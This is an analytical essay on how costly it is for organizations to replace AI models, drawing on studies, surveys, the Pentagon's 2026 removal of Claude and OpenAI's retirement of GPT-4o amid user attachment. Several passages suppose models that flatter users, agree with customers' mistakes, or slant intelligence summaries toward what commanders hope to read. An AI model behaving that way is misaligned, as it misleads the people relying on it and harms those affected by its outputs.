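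They also argue that a remedy in one part of society can cause trouble in another. If a government taxes AI companies to support people who have lost their jobs, it protects their incomes, but it also becomes less dependent on its citizens and makes them more dependent on it. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue and have less need to listen to their people. Companies that profit from AI can also use the money to lobby for weaker rules and influence public opinion, which helps them replace more workers.

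Kulveit and colleagues list the ease of retraining AI as one reason for depending on it. A firm can quickly copy an AI system or retrain it for a new task, while a person needs years to learn a profession. On this view, the features that make models easy to replace also make it easier to replace people with them. People may also stop investing in human skills as soon as they expect AI to take over a job, even before it can do the work.

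Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, makes a related argument in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). He compares society to a group walking to a restaurant. If you distract one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. In his story of a "production web", competition pushes companies to automate management, engineering and eventually everything else, until they no longer need people. The story ends the same way whether managers or engineers are replaced first. Shutting down or repairing one AI system, or even one company, may therefore not be enough. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, says that such outcomes depend more on the structure of a market than on what particular firms do.

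A defender can ask where the harm comes from if every company's AI serves the people who own and use it. Those people don't want to starve, and their AI could warn them and help them agree on rules. Critch would presumably answer that whoever slows down first loses ground to competitors. But he thinks repairing individual systems and easing the competition are both valuable and arguably both necessary.

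The defender can also fairly object that much of this is about a different problem. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a society that no longer needs its members, which would be a serious problem even if nobody had ever trained a model on human ratings.

### Who would test the replacement?

Dependence on AI as a whole does threaten swaps in one way. People may lose the knowledge of what a good answer looks like, which they need to judge whether a new model is better than the old one. If medical schools close because AI does the diagnosing, as Clarke fears, there may eventually be no doctors who can tell a better diagnostic model from a worse one. A hospital could use a third model to compare the two, but that model might have the same flaw as the others. The hospital could still change models by editing one line, but it would have no way of knowing which model to choose.

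Sienicki and Sienicki make a similar point about organizations. A manager may have the legal authority and physical access to switch off an AI system but be unable to do so in practice because nothing else can do the work. They think organizations can avoid this by keeping independent fallback systems and staff who know how to do the job, and by rehearsing the changeover.

Testing AI models takes far fewer people than doing their work. A hospital system with 5,000 doctors might need most of them to manage without AI, but perhaps 50 could check whether a new model's diagnoses are sound. Those 50 would have to keep seeing patients without AI to maintain their skills, and a competitor could save money by skipping this. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more a safeguard costs, the stronger the incentive to get around it. Still, paying 1% of the doctors to stay in practice is much cheaper than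 keeping a whole profession ready to take over, and a regulator could require every hospital to do it.

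## How much work it takes to move prompts and workflows

A developer can change the name of a model in seconds, but a business that has run an application for a year has usually fitted many other things to the old model, such as prompts and workflows. How long the switch takes depends on how many of them still work with the new model.

### What businesses fit to a model

A prompt is the text an application sends with each request to tell the model what to do. Some of that text states facts about the business, which carry over to any model. *The model is rarely the problem*, an account by the document-management company Box of its own work, describes a team that spent about 50 hours in one week on a prompt for reading a customer's charts and still fell short of the 99% accuracy it wanted. Among other things, the prompt lacked a rule that an accident on an electric scooter counts as a motor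 vehicle accident. A rival's model would need the same rule.

The rest of a prompt is wording that somebody found by trial and error, such as an instruction repeated three times because the old model kept ignoring it. This part may not carry over. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, gave eleven models yes-or-no questions about short passages, then removed one sentence at a time from each prompt and measured how far the model's confidence moved. For a typical pair of models, one model's confidence in its answers accounted for 72% of the variation in the other's, but the effects of removing sentences accounted for only 45%. So two models can agree on the answers while relying on different parts of the prompt. (The gap narrowed when the researchers compared only questions with the same correct answer.)

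Output formats matter when another program reads the answer. A person understands "7 October 2026" as easily as "2026-10-07", but a program that expects one may stop when it receives the other. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) gave language models chess positions with a list of the legal moves and asked for one of those moves in a fixed format. Between 0.2% and 9% of the moves were still illegal, and the researchers think bad formatting may explain some of them. Formatting errors are easy to catch, because a program can reject an unreadable answer and ask again.

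Many applications also let the model use tools, for instance to look up an order or issue a refund. Developers can increasingly keep the same connections to these tools when they switch models. TechTarget's *The operational reality of enterprise AI* describes the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to company data without writing new code for each connection. But models differ in how they use tools, so the new model may guess at an answer when the old one would have looked up the order.

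Developers often build a harness, the software that passes instructions and tools to a model, around the way one model behaves. Playtech's Romanian article *Companiile descoperă că schimbarea unui model AI nu se face cu un* reports that Ben Kus, Box's chief technology officer, gives this as a reason to test each new model in the harness where it will run. The article also describes a test in which the model Kimi K3 solved 63.3% of tasks in each of two harnesses, at a median cost per solved task of $18.34 in one and $3.28 in the other. A firm that tried the model only in the more expensive harness might wrongly conclude that it couldn't afford to switch.

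Fine-tuning is the hardest work to carry over to a new model. A firm that fine-tunes a model trains it further on the firm's own examples, which changes only that model's weights. The firm can keep the examples and repeat the training on a new model, but it needs specialists each time. PayPal fine-tuned a small model for its shopping agent and got better results, though not good enough for everything the agent had to do. Playtech reports that PayPal has since decided to rely less on fine-tuning, partly because the work starts again with each new model.

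A firm that replaces only its language model can usually keep its search index. An application that answers questions about a firm's documents first finds the relevant passages, often by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of text. A separate model computes these numbers, and Box's *The Half-Life of Our Agent Infrastructure Is Now Months* lists embeddings and the databases that store them as a different layer from the language model. If the firm also changes the embedding model, it has to process every document again, which takes mostly computer time.

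A test suite is a collection of sample requests with some way of judging the answers. It carries over well to a new model and makes each later swap less work, provided that the old model's answers aren't taken as the correct ones. GMI Cloud's *Migrating from a fixed model to routing*, a guide from a company that sells routing, recommends measuring the current model's quality before the side-by-side comparison. That works well for a firm that wants the same answers for less money. But if the firm is leaving because its model agrees with customers' mistakes, the new model's corrections will differ from the old answers, and a hurried tester may mark these improvements as faults.

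Staff habits partly carry over when a firm changes models. In *Enterprise AI Playbook*, Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson (2026) studied 51 company projects and found that projects using the same technology for the same purpose took anywhere from weeks to years. They attribute the difference to the organization, never to the model. If they are right, a firm that has worked out who checks the answers and who approves changes can reuse most of that with its next model. However, they looked for projects that had delivered value, so they were less likely to include firms whose projects failed because of a poor model.

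### Experiments on moving prompts

Lesort and colleagues' chess study also tested directly what happens to a prompt when the model changes. The researchers started eight models on the same one-line instruction, to find the single best move, and let six automatic methods search for better prompts for each of them. The methods reworded the instruction, added solved examples or did both. The search used 559 chess puzzles, and another 559 served as the test. The researchers then took the best prompt for each of seven models and ran it unchanged on the other seven. (The eighth, GPT-5.6 Luna, had no better prompt to lend than the original line.)

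In 31 of the 49 pairs, the model solved more puzzles with the borrowed prompt than with the one-line instruction. It solved fewer in 16 pairs and the same number in two. A prompt written for Jev 1.13, one of the weakest models in the study, improved the scores of all seven other models by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gained the most from a prompt written for it, rising from 26.3% of puzzles solved to 33.9% on average, but its best prompt lowered the scores of five of the other seven models.

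A firm that changes models has to compare its old prompt with the best prompt anyone could write for the new model, which is harder to beat than a one-line instruction. The study also found that models respond differently to solved examples. Adding them raised Flash Lite's score from 26.3% to 32.4% and lowered Luna's from 31.7% to 23.2%. A firm with a prompt full of examples therefore can't assume that they won't lower another model's score.

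Other results in the study support the objection. Four of the eight models showed no statistically clear gain from any of the six methods, so a firm leaving one of them would have lost little from giving up prompts tuned to it. The choice of model also mattered more than the choice of prompt. With the one-line instruction, scores ranged from about 6% to 32% across models, while the largest average gain from a better prompt was under eight points. The whole study, including 141 searches for better prompts, cost about $800, or less than $6 a search.

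Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, tested prompts more harshly. They gave six open-weight models a 1,749-character worked example of how to turn a request for a computer program into logical formulas. A procedure then deleted pieces of the example for as long as the model still gave the same output on two test cases, removing 65% of the text on average. The researchers gave each shortened prompt to the other five models, for a total of 30 transfers.

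With the models' randomness set to zero, 22 of the 30 transfers produced usable output. Those 22 averaged 78.1% accuracy, and eight of them were perfect. The average falls to about 57% if the eight unusable transfers count as zero. The shortened prompt from Qwen-2.5-32b failed on all five of the other models, while the one from the much smaller gemma-2-9b worked on all five, with 96.7% accuracy.

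The deletions probably removed cues that Qwen could do without but other models needed. In a repeat of the experiment with some randomness, Qwen's prompt was about 50% longer and worked on every other model with 93.4% accuracy. Few businesses shorten their prompts this much, so the study probably overstates how hard transfer is. But it tested only one narrow task on two cases, and a real application may have dozens of instructions that interact.

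Together, the two studies moderately support the objection. Most borrowed prompts do something useful, and a developer can often repair the others with little work by tuning them again. But the averages don't include the work of finding out whether a particular prompt needs repair. A developer will notice right away if programs can't read the output, but may miss a small loss of accuracy.

Where a business needs very few errors, checking a new model can easily take longer than rewriting the prompt. Suppose the old model is right 99% of the time and the new one 98%. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, a tester who wants an 80% chance of detecting that difference needs about 2,300 marked answers from each model, which would take roughly 150 hours to mark at two minutes an answer. Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% would need only about 200 answers from each, or 13 hours of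 marking. Giving both models the same questions can reduce these numbers.

Even a prompt that raises test scores may not help with the task it is meant for. Lesort and colleagues took prompts that had improved models' puzzle scores and had the models play up to ten moves against a strong chess program. The prompts did not improve the models' play by a statistically significant amount.

### What companies report

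In October 2026, the technology news outlet VentureBeat ran the survey closest to this question. It asked people who work on AI projects at companies with at least 100 employees whether they had, in the past twelve months, swapped the model in a system already in use. According to Playtech, 47% had. Of these, 70% needed at least several weeks of engineering work beyond the swap itself, and 36% needed more than a month. Another 13% found the swap almost effortless.

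In 55% of cases, the new model did at least as well as the old one. In the other 45%, performance fell, the company had to rebuild part of the application, or it went back to the old model. The 45% figure combines very different outcomes, since a company that rebuilds part of its application may end up improving it.

Playtech gives no sample size. An earlier survey in the same series, VentureBeat's *The Agentic Reckoning* (2026), had 132 respondents. If the October survey was about as large, only about 62 companies had swapped a model, and about eight of them found it easy. The 45% figure could then be off by twelve points either way. An error of that size would not change the finding that most swaps took weeks.

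Zapier's *Nearly 3 in 4 enterprises say losing AI vendors would disrupt* reports a survey of 500 American executives about changing AI suppliers. Of the executives, 89% thought they could switch within four weeks, and 54% within five working days. Two-thirds had tried to move between AI platforms. Of those, 42% said the move went smoothly, and 58% said it failed or took much more effort than they expected.

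Zapier sells software that connects applications to AI models, and advertises that customers can change models without rebuilding those connections. It therefore benefits if executives believe that switching is hard without its help. The 58% figure also combines switches that failed with switches that went worse than expected. It could include a company that planned for one day and took a week, although a week is very quick compared with replacing water pipes or a tax system.

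The two surveys agree more than they first appear to. In VentureBeat's, 64% of swaps took a month or less, so the executives who allowed four weeks were only somewhat optimistic. Those who allowed five days were far more so, because only 30% of VentureBeat's swaps needed less than several weeks of extra work. On this evidence, customers can typically replace a model in weeks, and can do it in days for a minority of applications already in use.

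Many teams on Vercel's gateway take up a new model within days of its launch, not after weeks like these. The difference may be partly in whether someone checks the model's output. TechRadar notes that switching a programmer's code editor to a new model is fairly painless. The programmer reads each suggestion before using it and can return to the old model at once. Nobody checks a customer-service system's replies in this way, so the company has to test the new model beforehand. Most of the companies in these surveys also presumably chose when to move, unlike the Pentagon when it had to replace Claude.

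A company may need longer still if it changes where the model runs. ITWeb's *Rising token costs and governance force AI adoption strategy rethink* reports that 58% of respondents in a survey commissioned by the software company Cloudera said moving work between the cloud and their own computers had required costly redesign. Companies make this kind of move when they replace a hosted model with an open-weight one on their own machines. Cloudera sells software for running work in both places, so it too has a commercial interest in the result.

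A company can switch off a bad model before its replacement is ready. In Cloudera's survey, 98% of organizations worldwide had withdrawn an AI system because of errors or unexpected behaviour. But Monte Carlo's *Two-thirds (64%) of Enterprise Leaders and Engineers Rushed AI Agents* (2026), a survey of 260 people by a company that sells monitoring software, found that 36% could not disable or roll back a failing agent within minutes. Switching off a model can also disrupt the business. In Zapier's survey, 47% of executives said that at least one important business function would stop working properly if their main AI supplier closed tomorrow, and another 27% relied on AI suppliers for most or all of their operations.

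### When a move pays for itself

In an invented example, a firm manages flats for landlords and uses a model to decide which repairs are urgent. The model tends to rate a leak as not urgent when the landlord says it can wait, and the firm loses $2,000 a month because its plumbers have to go back to leaks that have got worse. Moving to a better model would take one engineer 400 hours, or ten weeks. At $100 an hour, the move would cost $40,000 and pay for itself after 20 months.

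Many firms would not wait that long. If this one expects every project to repay its cost within a year, it will spend at most $24,000 on the move, which buys 240 hours of work. The risk of failure makes the move less attractive still. If there were a 45% chance that the new model was no better, the expected saving would fall to $1,100 a month, and the firm would need about 36 months to recover its money. (Treating all of VentureBeat's 45% as failures in this way is harsh, since some of those companies kept the new model.)

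If the provider will retire the firm's current model in a year, the firm has to spend the $40,000 whatever it decides now. Moving now brings that expense forward by a year but saves $24,000 in the meantime, so the firm should move now unless doing so would also make it move again sooner. Retirements support the objection because they force companies to do work they might otherwise have put off for years.

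The calculation so far leaves out the tenants. Suppose the neglected leaks cost them $30,000 a month in ruined belongings and medical bills, and few of them sue. The total harm is then $32,000 a month, and the savings to the firm and tenants combined would cover the cost of the move in about five weeks. But the firm itself would still save only $2,000 a month and need 20 months to recover its money. If it insists on doing so within a year, it stays with the old model. At the end of that year, it is $16,000 better off than if it had moved, while its tenants are $360,000 worse off.

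The private benefit of switching is far smaller than the social benefit, because the damage here falls on people who never chose the model and whose ratings never reached its developer. The earlier condition for switching, that *qH* must exceed *S*, predicts what a firm will do only if *H* is the harm that the firm itself suffers. Likewise, the argument that customers will leave once a model does serious damage depends on the damage falling on those customers.

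Someone outside the firm has to close this gap, and a government could, because the obstacle isn't technical. If tenants could recover their losses in court, the firm would face the full $32,000 a month and would want to move immediately. A regulator could also order the change. Low switching costs make such rules easier to impose, since an order to spend $40,000 is easier to defend than an order to rebuild a power station.

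### Whether the costs are falling

Defenders of the objection can reply that these figures describe a young industry and that switching is becoming less work. *Kimi K3*, an article by the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, describes growing use of a common interface that makes switching "easy and cheap". The Daily Upside's *‘Modelmaxxing’ Replaces ‘Tokenmaxxing’ for Firms Grappling With AI Costs* reports that 73% of roughly 100 respondents to a survey by the research firm IDC in late 2025 were using or testing AI-driven routing, in which software chooses a model for each request. A company that already sends some of its requests to a second model has done much of the work of moving to it.

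Software can also do more of the prompt writing. In *No Loss, No Gain*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) had one model revise another's prompt by studying examples of its successes and failures. They kept a revision only if it scored better on separate examples. On five difficult reasoning tasks, average accuracy rose from 77% to 94%. The method needed fewer than 80 trial prompts, while earlier methods generally needed more than 300.

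Automatic tuning needs a score to optimize, however. The reasoning tasks had known answers, which personal advice lacks. A firm might use its customers' thumbs-up clicks as the score instead, but it would then be selecting prompts for approval, just as developers select models. If the firm moved to a model that flatters less, this tuning could bring the flattery back.

Coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, could take over much of the remaining work. If they did everything in the property firm's move except the 150 hours of marking answers, the cost would fall from $40,000 to $15,000, and the firm would recover it in seven and a half months. To cut the cost much further, the firm would have to let a model mark the answers too, and would need some reason to trust the model to judge when a leak can wait.

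Gateways and coding agents were already on sale during the year that VentureBeat asked about, and most swaps still took weeks. Companies may not have learned to use these tools well yet, or they may have been building more complicated applications as each part of the work got easier. In *The Half Life of Agent Infrastructure*, a talk about how Box rebuilt its agents, Kus (2026) recommends designing systems so that their parts are easy to replace. He adds that repeated rebuilding takes labour and damages trust and morale, and that reviewing new technology regularly doesn't mean adopting it every time.

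Falling costs would still help the tenants, because the flaw loses the firm $2,000 a month. If the move cost $4,000, it would pay for itself in two months, and the firm would probably make it without thinking about the tenants. A flaw that earns the firm money is harder to fix. If the agreeable model appealed to landlords and brought in an extra $3,000 a month, the firm would gain $1,000 a month by keeping it, and would do so even if switching were free.

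## What happened when organizations were forced to switch

In 2026, the US Defense Department's leaders ordered it to stop using Anthropic's model, Claude. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, Anthropic insisted on two restrictions, and the talks broke down. Although bad answers didn't prompt the order, the removal is still a good test of how easily a model can be replaced, because people made conflicting predictions about how long it would take.

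### What Claude did for the department

Claude reached the military's classified networks in 2024, before any rival. The military used it mainly to summarize intelligence reports and find patterns in them faster than an analyst could, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Staff also used it to search large datasets, and programmers used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software.

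Claude was also part of Palantir's Maven Smart System, which analyses intelligence and identifies potential targets. Maven relied on many prompts and workflows built with Claude Code. In early March, Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* reported that Palantir would have to replace Claude with another model and rebuild parts of Maven. Reuters could not find out how long that would take.

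Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, thought the Pentagon used Claude more like a chatbot than an agent. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, she said it sat on top of existing software and wasn't connected to anything that could fire a weapon. This limited the work of replacing it, because Palantir could keep the data and much of the underlying platform.

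The department tied itself more closely to Maven while it was getting rid of Claude. Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system* (2026) says that Maven still used Claude in March, when the department reportedly made it a "program of record", a status that makes Maven easier for the whole military to adopt. Defenders of the objection can point out that the model was replaceable, but critics can respond that the department's dependence on AI grew during the replacement.

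### Minutes, six months or eighteen

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models and to install new ones", and the magazine reported that the swap itself would take minutes. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth allowed six months for the whole phase-out. But Joe Saunders, chief executive of the government contractor RunSafe Security, said that certification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaced an existing one, according to Military Times. Counting from March 2026, certification would have lasted until some time between March and September 2027.

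Certification is the review in which security officials approve software before it can run on a classified or military network. Most users of a gateway never need it to switch models. Approval of one model does not cover the next, so the department has to repeat the review at each swap, even if every prompt works perfectly with the new model. Kahn called software changes inside the Pentagon "excruciating" and said that even installing Microsoft Office took many months.

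### How long the removal took

The deadline moved twice. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) traced the changes through the department's memos.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Deadline for removal |
|---|---|---|
| February 27 | Hegseth announces the ban | August 27 |
| March 6 | Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, orders removal within 180 days | September 2 |
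| April 2 | Davies issues a second, almost identical order | September 29 |
| May 21 | The Air Force issues its own order | |
| July 9 | The Air Force Research Laboratory writes to its contractors | September 1, for these contractors |

On September 10, Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that "about 90% has transitioned". *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him as saying that all the Maven work had moved "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Michael did not say whether the 90% referred to systems, users or requests.

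MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk* reports that a spokesperson confirmed in October that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. But several people told the BBC that the department had still been using Claude the week before, for research, analysis and gathering intelligence. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"*, a Polish summary of the BBC's findings, adds that the sources described Claude as part of Maven. If Claude was still working inside Maven that week, Michael was wrong in September. He and the BBC's sources could both be right if Palantir had moved its workflows by then and analysts elsewhere in the department kept using Claude.

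The removal therefore took between seven and eight months from Hegseth's announcement, one to two months longer than his original limit, but finished at least four months before the earliest date in Saunders's forecast. The department was reporting only its own removal, however. In November the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer was still warning contractors that relied on Anthropic's models about legal risk and disruption in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), so some of them had presumably not finished.

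### Where the time went

Certification seems to have gone faster than Saunders expected, partly because the department had begun it before the ban. It approved xAI for classified work in the week of Hegseth's announcement, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). By May 1 it had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies in classified systems, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. These agreements don't show that any replacement was working by then. But if Michael was right that Maven had moved "months" before September 10, at least one replacement was running on Maven by about early July. In that case, certification and rebuilding together took less than five months.

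Saunders may still have been right about ordinary practice. He was talking about replacing one system with another, whereas the department kept Maven and changed the model inside it. The department also sets its own rules for approving software, so its leaders can speed up a review when they want the result, which a hospital that needs an outside regulator's approval couldn't do. But a hurried review could miss faults that reviewers are supposed to find before anyone relies on the software, and Michael did not describe how thoroughly they had checked the new models.

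Much of the delay came from passing the order down, not from software. After Davies's second order, the Air Force took 49 days to issue its own, which was less than a page long. Its research laboratory formally notified contractors 49 days after that, though it had told some of them earlier. By then, 98 of the 180 days had passed.

The contractors then had until August 1 to report every use of Anthropic's products. Breaking Defense points out that this can be difficult because software companies build on one another's products, so a buyer may not know which model an application uses. Contractors have to find out which programs use Claude before they can start replacing it.

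Litigation directly added about four weeks to the 180-day period. *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that Anthropic had sued and that a court granted a preliminary injunction in late March. About a week later, Davies issued her second order, which no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk" and restarted the 180 days. The timing suggests that the ruling prompted the new order, but the department did not answer Breaking Defense's questions.

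The lawsuits also gave people a reason to wait. Suppose a contractor would have to spend $100,000 to move off Claude and another $100,000 to move back, and it thinks there is a 40% chance that a court will lift the ban before the deadline. Moving immediately, and returning if the ban is lifted, would cost $140,000 on average, compared with $60,000 for waiting for the ruling. Waiting is better unless it puts a valuable contract at risk.

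Contractors could still hope until four days before the deadline that the courts would lift the ban. A California court ruled for Anthropic on August 27, and an appeals court in Washington upheld the ban under a different law only on September 25, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The case was still open in late October because Anthropic had asked for a rehearing, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*.

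The same reasoning applies to a model that people suspect is flawed. A customer who thinks the provider will probably fix the problem next month has good reason not to spend $100,000 on switching this month, and may reason the same way next month.

Some staff didn't want to give Claude up. One Pentagon technologist told reporters that colleagues were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to build workflows. The chief information officer of another federal agency also planned to delay, hoping for a settlement. An IT contractor complained that staff had only just become comfortable with AI. Hegseth had announced the ban the day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran, so analysts had to give up Claude during a war in which they were using it.

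Some of the late use may have been within the rules. Davies could grant exemptions beyond the six months for critical work with no viable alternative, according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). The BBC could not establish why the department had missed its deadline.

These causes overlapped, so nobody can divide the seven months among them, but the dates suggest that engineering was not the main obstacle. Maven, the hardest case anyone described, apparently switched by the summer, while the formal notice to the Air Force laboratory's contractors went out only in July. The hidden-cost reply still holds, but in a different form from the one its defenders usually give. A large organization can need months to replace a model because it is slow to pass on orders and find out what it owns, even when its engineers could do the work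 sooner.

### What the change did to the work

Officials gave dates and a percentage for the phase-out but did not say how much it cost. The clearest sign of lost work is an official's statement in March that staff had gone back to searching some datasets by hand with tools such as Microsoft Excel. Programmers complained about losing Claude Code and agents they had built to sift through data.

By the autumn, the people in charge were describing the change as painless. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said on television on October 11 that the department had already replaced Claude with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). He said the replacements included models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Michael said that Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT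 "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either.

Neither man is a neutral witness. Michael had led the failed negotiations with Anthropic, and Sankar said in the same interview that customers' ability to choose and switch models was driving Palantir's commercial growth. The contractors who predicted trouble also had preferences, and one called Claude "the best" and Grok inconsistent. The disruption may have been real in March and over by October, as the new models improved and people got used to them. But if some staff spent part of that period using Excel for tasks they had previously done with Claude, it is hard to believe that there was "no operational impact" throughout.

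One official's comparison shows how easily people can blame a model for the limits of the system around it. The official paid for Claude at home and could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems, but attributed the difference to what surrounded the model. GenAI.mil, the department's platform for unclassified work, had no API access, and the official couldn't build agents or connect the model to email. Putting Claude back on that platform would not have removed any of these limits.

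Kahn studies automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. She expected it to be somewhat worse just after the change, because staff would keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while the new model made others. This problem wouldn't show up in any schedule, and her concern applies to any swap, including one from a worse model to a better one.

The next switch should take less work. Michael thought it had been a mistake to rely on a single model, whichever company made it, and the department now uses several. Palantir seems to have changed too. In March its chief executive, Alex Karp, said that its products were integrated with Anthropic's models and would "probably" work with others in future, according to Bloomberg Law's *Palantir Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon Spat* (2026). By October, Sankar was describing a system in which application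 developers choose the model. The department gained this flexibility only after a crisis forced it to switch, and a customer that has had no such crisis may still have everything built on one model.

### Private companies under the same pressure

Smaller organizations at least started faster. Within days of the ban, ten defence companies backed by the investment firm J2 Ventures had cut back their use of Claude for military work and begun to replace it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. Their investor described the start of the work, so this account doesn't show when they finished. They also had a strong reason to hurry, since many depended on large defence contracts.

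A customer that loses a model for only a few weeks needs a second model that it has already tested, even if that model is somewhat worse. Harris and Cho note that the US Commerce Department reportedly placed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on June 12 and lifted them on June 30. Most swaps in VentureBeat's survey took at least several weeks of extra work, so a customer that began rebuilding for a rival's model during those 18 days might well have got the old one back before finishing.

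### If the reason had been a flaw

Repairing a model first requires someone to notice a flaw, but nobody had to notice one in Claude because Hegseth ordered the department to remove it. His order named the model, set a date and came from someone who could end careers. One official said that staff complied because "no one wants to end their career over this". Even so, the removal took more than seven months. A flaw that users like, or that they disagree about, is unlikely to lead to such an order.

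The department also didn't need to check whether the new models shared the old one's faults, because it wanted suppliers that would accept its terms of use. The phase-out is therefore evidence about *S*, the cost of a swap, but not about *q*, the share of the harm that the new model removes. If Claude had been slanting its summaries towards what commanders hoped to read, the department could have replaced it everywhere, on schedule, with models that did the same, and Michael's figure would still have been 90%.

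The delay would also have mattered far more. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News in March that the military was using AI to help process roughly a thousand potential targets a day, and was striking most of them. If a flaw had spoiled the analysis of one target in a hundred, it would have produced ten bad analyses a day, or more than 2,000 in seven months at the same pace.

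## Whether users will let a model go

People can grow fond of an AI model, and the distress of losing it makes switching harder, even for someone who chats with it at home and has no prompts to move or certification to wait for. Without that attachment, the switch should take about a minute. In August 2025, enough people were distressed at losing GPT-4o that within a week OpenAI reversed its decision to withdraw it.

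### How OpenAI retired GPT-4o

Wu (2026) calculates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that GPT-4o, which came out on May 13, 2024, was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o without warning. Users protested within hours, many under the hashtag #Keep4o. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within five days, according to Clubic's *Pourquoi l'abandon de ChatGPT-4o par OpenAI crée un tollé* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026).

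On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave users about two weeks' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 641 days after the model's release. It said it had restored the model because some paying users needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming and preferred GPT-4o's style and warmth. It also said that it had since worked on the personality of its newer models, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day.

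Even then, some users could still use the model. Business and education customers could keep it in their customized versions of ChatGPT for another seven weeks, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, and developers could still reach it through the API. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, gives October 23, 2026, as the end date for the oldest API version. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives January 14 for the rest.

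| Date | Who lost GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| August 7, 2025 | Most ChatGPT users, though paying users soon got it back |
| February 13, 2026 | Paying individual users |
| February 17, 2026 | Developers using the API version that tracked the one in ChatGPT |
| April 3, 2026 | Business and education customers with customized versions |
| October 23, 2026 (planned) | Developers using the original version of May 2024 |
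| January 14, 2027 (planned) | Developers using the remaining versions |

OpenAI could technically have done all of this in a day. It spread the work over 17 months, presumably as much to avoid disrupting customers' software as to spare people's feelings.

The 0.1% figure may understate how many users were attached to GPT-4o, though the group could still have been tiny. Free users had lost the model for good in August, according to Mint's *OpenAI accused of ‘betrayal', sent ChatGPT cancellation warnings after GPT-4o shutdown*. If OpenAI counted them too, the share among people who could choose GPT-4o was higher. If one user in twenty paid, for instance, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with a choice. Paying users also had to pick the old model over the default, and a daily count would usually miss someone who went back to it once a week. Clubic points out that 0.1% of 800 million users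 is still 800,000 people.

### What the protesters wrote

Most of what researchers know about these people comes from their posts. For *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), Lai collected 1,482 English posts with the #Keep4o hashtag from August 6 to 14, 2025. Two researchers read every post and marked which of ten themes it contained. About 27% of the posts showed relational attachment, in which the writer treated the model as a friend or companion. What Lai calls instrumental dependency appeared in 13%, and 6.3% showed both.

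Few of the posts in the 13% were about using GPT-4o to get work done. Lai's category also includes posts from people who felt validated and understood by the model, and there were 143 of these, compared with 55 about productivity. Almost half of the posts in the category also expressed relational attachment. Some users did describe real losses at work. One had used the model as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden removal a huge blow.

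Attachment may also vary between countries. In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from August 8 and 9, mostly from the social network X, and found attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. English speakers more often joked or criticized the company. Naito suggests that the difference arises because Japanese culture encourages people to define themselves more through their relationships.

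Naito's coding rules may have widened the gap. Naito and a language model each sorted the posts, and Naito settled the 27 disagreements. The rules put ambiguous posts in the more emotional category, and posts with an unclear emotional tone were more common in Japanese. If all 27 had been Japanese posts wrongly counted as attachment, the Japanese share would fall to 42%, close to the English one. Some of the disagreements were about English jokes, so a real difference probably remains, at least among people who posted in those two days.

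Wu followed the movement for much longer, collecting 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model the posts were about, sorted them. Of these posts, 22,879 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and each could count towards two reasons.

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or continuity | 36.7% |
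| Style and quality of its answers | 30.6% |
| Users' rights | 29.3% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28.2% |
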